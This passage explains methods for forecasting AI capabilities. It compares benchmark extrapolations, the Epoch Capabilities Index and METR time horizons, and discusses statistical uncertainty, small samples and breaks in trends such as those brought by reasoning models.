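Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for most benchmarks because scores depend so much on the harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their own simple harness, which allowed 50 messages, and 62% in the best public one. The low forecast uses only results from the simple harness, while the high forecast adds the best scores from public leaderboards. They made only one forecast for RE-Bench, based on eight models' scores from METR. A score of 1 on RE-Bench equals the expert baseline.

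| Benchmark | January 2026, low | January 2026, high | Date of strong performance, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the better harnesses. With the simple harness, the forecast for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified moves to January 2028.

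The clearest check is on SWE-bench Verified. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best score at about 75% in August 2025, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* had predicted 85% by the end of that month. In November, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the highest results published by January 2026. The high forecast of 87% was therefore about 6 points too high. Testing the low forecast of 54% would require running January 2026 models in the original harness, with its 50-message limit.

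The RE-Bench forecast can be checked only roughly. The benchmark's problems have an eight-hour limit, and the longest time horizon METR had measured by mid-January 2026 was about five hours. This is consistent with a score below the expert baseline but can't distinguish 0.73 from 0.5 or 0.9. The forecast interval for reaching a score of 1 covers almost eight years, so very few outcomes could have contradicted it.

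Pimpale and colleagues had worried about the opposite error. Their method counts only pretraining compute and leaves out inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works on an answer. Most of their data also came from models built before OpenAI's o1 made long reasoning common. A reasoning model's score depends on how long it is allowed to think, and neither its release date nor its Elo rating reflects that setting. A formula could include inference compute, but forecasters would then have to predict how much of it future evaluators will allow.

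The omission should have made the forecasts too low, so something else probably raised the high one. One possible cause is the assumption that a perfect agent would score 100%. If faulty tests put the real limit at 93%, a forecast of 87% becomes about 81%. The leaderboard scores also came from different harnesses, and some of their rapid rise may have been a one-time gain from better engineering, which the curve extended into the future.

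### Putting benchmarks on one scale

A forecast based on one benchmark runs out when the best models solve nearly everything. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by joining easy benchmarks to hard ones. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who give every model a capability $C_m$ and every benchmark a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

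$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

This is the IRT formula with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks. The slope is steep if a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because models then go quickly from solving few of them to solving most.

Suppose model A has taken only an easy benchmark and model B only a hard one, and each scored 50%. Model C scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, C's ability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are 3 units apart. Because A and B each scored 50%, their abilities are also 3 units apart, even though they have no benchmark in common. The formula predicts that A would score about 5% on the hard benchmark.

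Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit determines only differences in capability, and rescaling them all by the same factor fits equally well, so the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A single capability score doesn't show which domains a model is strongest in. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. When only software engineering benchmarks are included, Fable leads 167 to 164. The index also depends on how researchers divide tests into benchmarks, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

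Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a new record on release. The record rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. Another Epoch AI estimate puts the latter rate at 16.6. Extending the line for reasoning models to January 1, 2027 gives a score of 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model.

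This line, which uses data from September 1, 2026, has already had one small test. It gives 166.4 for October 1, and GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI was testing on its own work that month, scored 166. But the interval assumes the trend stays linear, and it includes only uncertainty in the scores, the slope and the scatter around the line.

### Progress in human working time

An ECI of 170 has no obvious meaning outside the index. Time horizons use a more familiar unit, the length of task a model can complete half the time. METR's original data showed the best time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When METR moved to its larger task suite, keeping the old estimates for the earliest models, the doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days.

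Time horizons have recently grown faster than the long-run trend. On January 14, 2026, the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours to allow for a recent speed-up, and gave a 20% chance that the figure would exceed 40. Five weeks later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By November, the best models could reportedly complete tasks of about a work week, or 40 hours. Growing from 5 hours to 40 in about a year means doubling roughly every four months.

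The unit is less even than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount every time its human length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible function $f$ that they estimated from the data:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

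$P$ is the chance that model $j$ solves a task that takes people time $t$, $\alpha_j$ is the model's ability, and $\beta$ is the same for every model. The function rises almost steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This version also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

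The time horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 92 minutes for o3 (April 2025). Models therefore crossed the flat stretch during those two years, and some of the apparent progress may reflect the choice of tasks. Forecasts that start from today's models depend instead on how difficulty rises for tasks longer than a working day, and there is little evidence about that. METR's suite had 31 tasks that were at least eight hours long, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them.

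Errors in those human times affect the level more than the trend. ErnestScribbler found that if all of METR's experts were unusually fast or slow, by as much as individual experts typically differ, every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time would hardly change, because multiplying all the points by the same number moves the trend line up or down without tilting it. But forecasting when models will reach a one-month time horizon requires the level too. At a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 moves that date by about five months.

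### Predicting time horizons from ECI

Evaluators can calculate ECI from published scores, while a new time horizon usually takes METR at least a week or two. Ho and colleagues therefore tested whether ECI's underlying capability score predicts time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. The result is

$$h=e^{3.69\,C-4.58}$$

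where $C$ is capability on their original scale and $h$ is the time horizon in minutes. Individual benchmarks usually did worse. The median R² was 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data, and SWE-bench Verified was worse than guessing the average.

The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year on the original scale, which multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year and doubles it every four months. METR's measurements later grew at a similar rate.

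Predictions for single models are rougher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the original scale, so one ECI point is about 0.042 units on that scale. The table uses this ratio to convert current ECI scores into time horizons. The two Claude models came out after Ho and colleagues collected their data.

| Model | ECI | Time horizon from the formula | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
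| GPT-5 | 150 | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | 3.0 hours | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 6.5 hours | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same ECI, but Opus has about twice the time horizon. METR's tasks are mostly software work, at which Claude models do better than you would expect from their general scores. Each prediction is within a factor of two of METR's estimate, even though Epoch AI and METR have both revised their scales since the original fit. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model with a one-hour time horizon from one with a ten-hour horizon, but not to rank models with similar horizons.

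Ho and colleagues also extended the capability trend to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. No task in METR's suite was close to that long, so the conversion assumes that the formula still holds far outside the range where anyone has tested it.

### How often fitted trends hold

ECI and time horizons both average over many tasks, and averages tend to be more predictable than their parts. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Owen could predict overall performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but not performance on the individual tasks.

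Performance on single tasks is often hard to forecast. In Lourie, Hu and Cho's 2025 reanalysis, only 39% of tasks improved predictably as loss fell. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could also change the pattern completely. The 39% applies to one set of tasks and models and is not a general success rate for forecasts, but it is a good reason not to trust a curve just because it fits the small models well.

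Later work gives some grounds for optimism. Forecasts using Patel and colleagues' metrics had less than half the average error of extrapolations from loss, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues reliably forecast math scores over fairly short extrapolations. Each study covered only one family of models. A forecast of the frontier in two years has to cover unknown models from several companies, so its errors should be larger.

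### What ten models can show

Ho and colleagues found six individual benchmarks that beat their index at predicting time horizons, but each had at most 13 models in common with METR's data. FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, had an R² of 0.97 with only about ten models. They warn that very high correlations are much easier to get with so few data points.

The same problem affects the proxies for existing models. In the NVIDIA study of recorded agent runs, Decisive-Action BPB had a Spearman correlation of 0.964 with the scores of ten post-trained models. A standard way to find the uncertainty is to convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly symmetric:

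$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},\qquad z\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $\rho=0.964$, $z$ is 2.00. With $n=10$ the margin is 0.74, so the interval for $z$ runs from 1.26 to 2.74. Converting back gives a 95% interval for $\rho$ of about 0.85 to 0.99. A variant of the formula designed for rank correlations lowers the bottom of the interval to about 0.80. With 50 models and the same correlation, the first formula would give an interval of about 0.94 to 0.98.

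These calculations treat the models as independent, which they rarely are. The ten models in the NVIDIA study include at least two of the company's own Nemotron models, and the samples in Patel and colleagues' ranking test and in PACE also include many closely related models. Related models share training data and methods, so if a proxy overrates one, it will probably overrate the others too. Each additional related model therefore adds less new evidence than an unrelated one would.

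Survey researchers have a rough formula for this situation:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)r}$$

where $k$ is the number of models per family and $r$ measures how alike relatives are, from 0 to 1. Ten models in five pairs with $r=0.6$ count as about six independent models. The interval for a correlation of 0.964 then widens to roughly 0.72 to 1.00.

Forecasts over time have a related weakness, because almost any two quantities that rose steadily over the same years will correlate strongly, whether or not one helps to predict the other. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, for example, a straight line through time or compute accounted for over 91% of the variation in the frontier's Elo rating or PC-1. A proxy would be more convincing if it also predicted which models were above or below the trend for their release date.

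### The right order and the wrong level

A proxy can rank every model correctly and still give a bad forecast. Suppose three models have proxy values of 0, 1 and 2 and benchmark scores of 5%, 12% and 27%, so the proxy ranks them perfectly. For a future model with a proxy value of 4, a straight line fitted to these points predicts 48%, while an S-curve through them predicts 73%. Both curves preserve the order, so a rank correlation can't help the forecaster choose between them.

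Lewis (2026) makes a broader version of this point in *General capability*. To say that AI progress is accelerating, we need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does for temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, and that a small gain in a benchmark score may reflect a large or a small gain in real ability. ECI's constant rise of 14 points a year is therefore constant only on ECI's own scale. Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by predicting a concrete result, such as the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model will solve by a certain date.

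A future model's score is hardest to predict when current models score close to zero. Suppose the best model has a capability of 2 on Ho and colleagues' scale and scores 1% on a new benchmark. A curve with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 6.6 fits this result, and so does one with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 4.3. For a model with a capability of 5, the first curve predicts a score of 17% and the second predicts 80%. Weaker models' scores don't help to choose between the curves, because both predict nearly zero for them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make its forecasts for those benchmarks too low.

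A more sensitive measurement, such as how well a model predicts a reference solution, may show steady improvement while the evaluation score is still flat. But the forecaster has to guess at what value of that measurement the score will start to rise, because no existing model has reached it.

### When training methods change

Reasoning models broke the earlier trend in capability. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the best models over the following year. The gap had grown by June 2026, when Epoch AI's extended trend line for models without reasoning gives an ECI of about 144. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.

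A formula that converts a proxy into a score can also fail when training changes. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but very different capabilities, so a formula that predicted ECI from loss would have failed even with a perfect forecast of the loss. In 2026, OpenAI's loss trend bent sharply, but its ECI trend did not.

The right curve is hard to choose even in hindsight. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each one to earlier data and tested it on later models, mainly those from the next six months. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall on the three measures that sped up, but several accelerating curves did about as well on each measure. These curves give very different forecasts for 2028. The two-line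 fit also depends on knowing when reasoning models arrived, and it cannot predict when the next break in the trend will come.

Forecasters might at least notice a break soon after it happens. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. On the real data, it dated the break to April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models, so the cause of the best-known acceleration is not entirely settled.

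Another break may already be under way if AI is speeding up AI research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's own capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since that month. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't easily check this. If the effect is real and continues, straight-line forecasts of capability will be too low.

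The opposite error is more likely for work that is hard to check automatically. The measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly cover programming and math, where reinforcement learning works well because a program can check the answers. METR's November 2026 update also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although their time horizons on software tasks were still growing exponentially. A forecaster who uses those time horizons to predict how well models will give legal advice or choose research directions is assuming that progress carries over, and the conversion formulas provide no evidence that it does.
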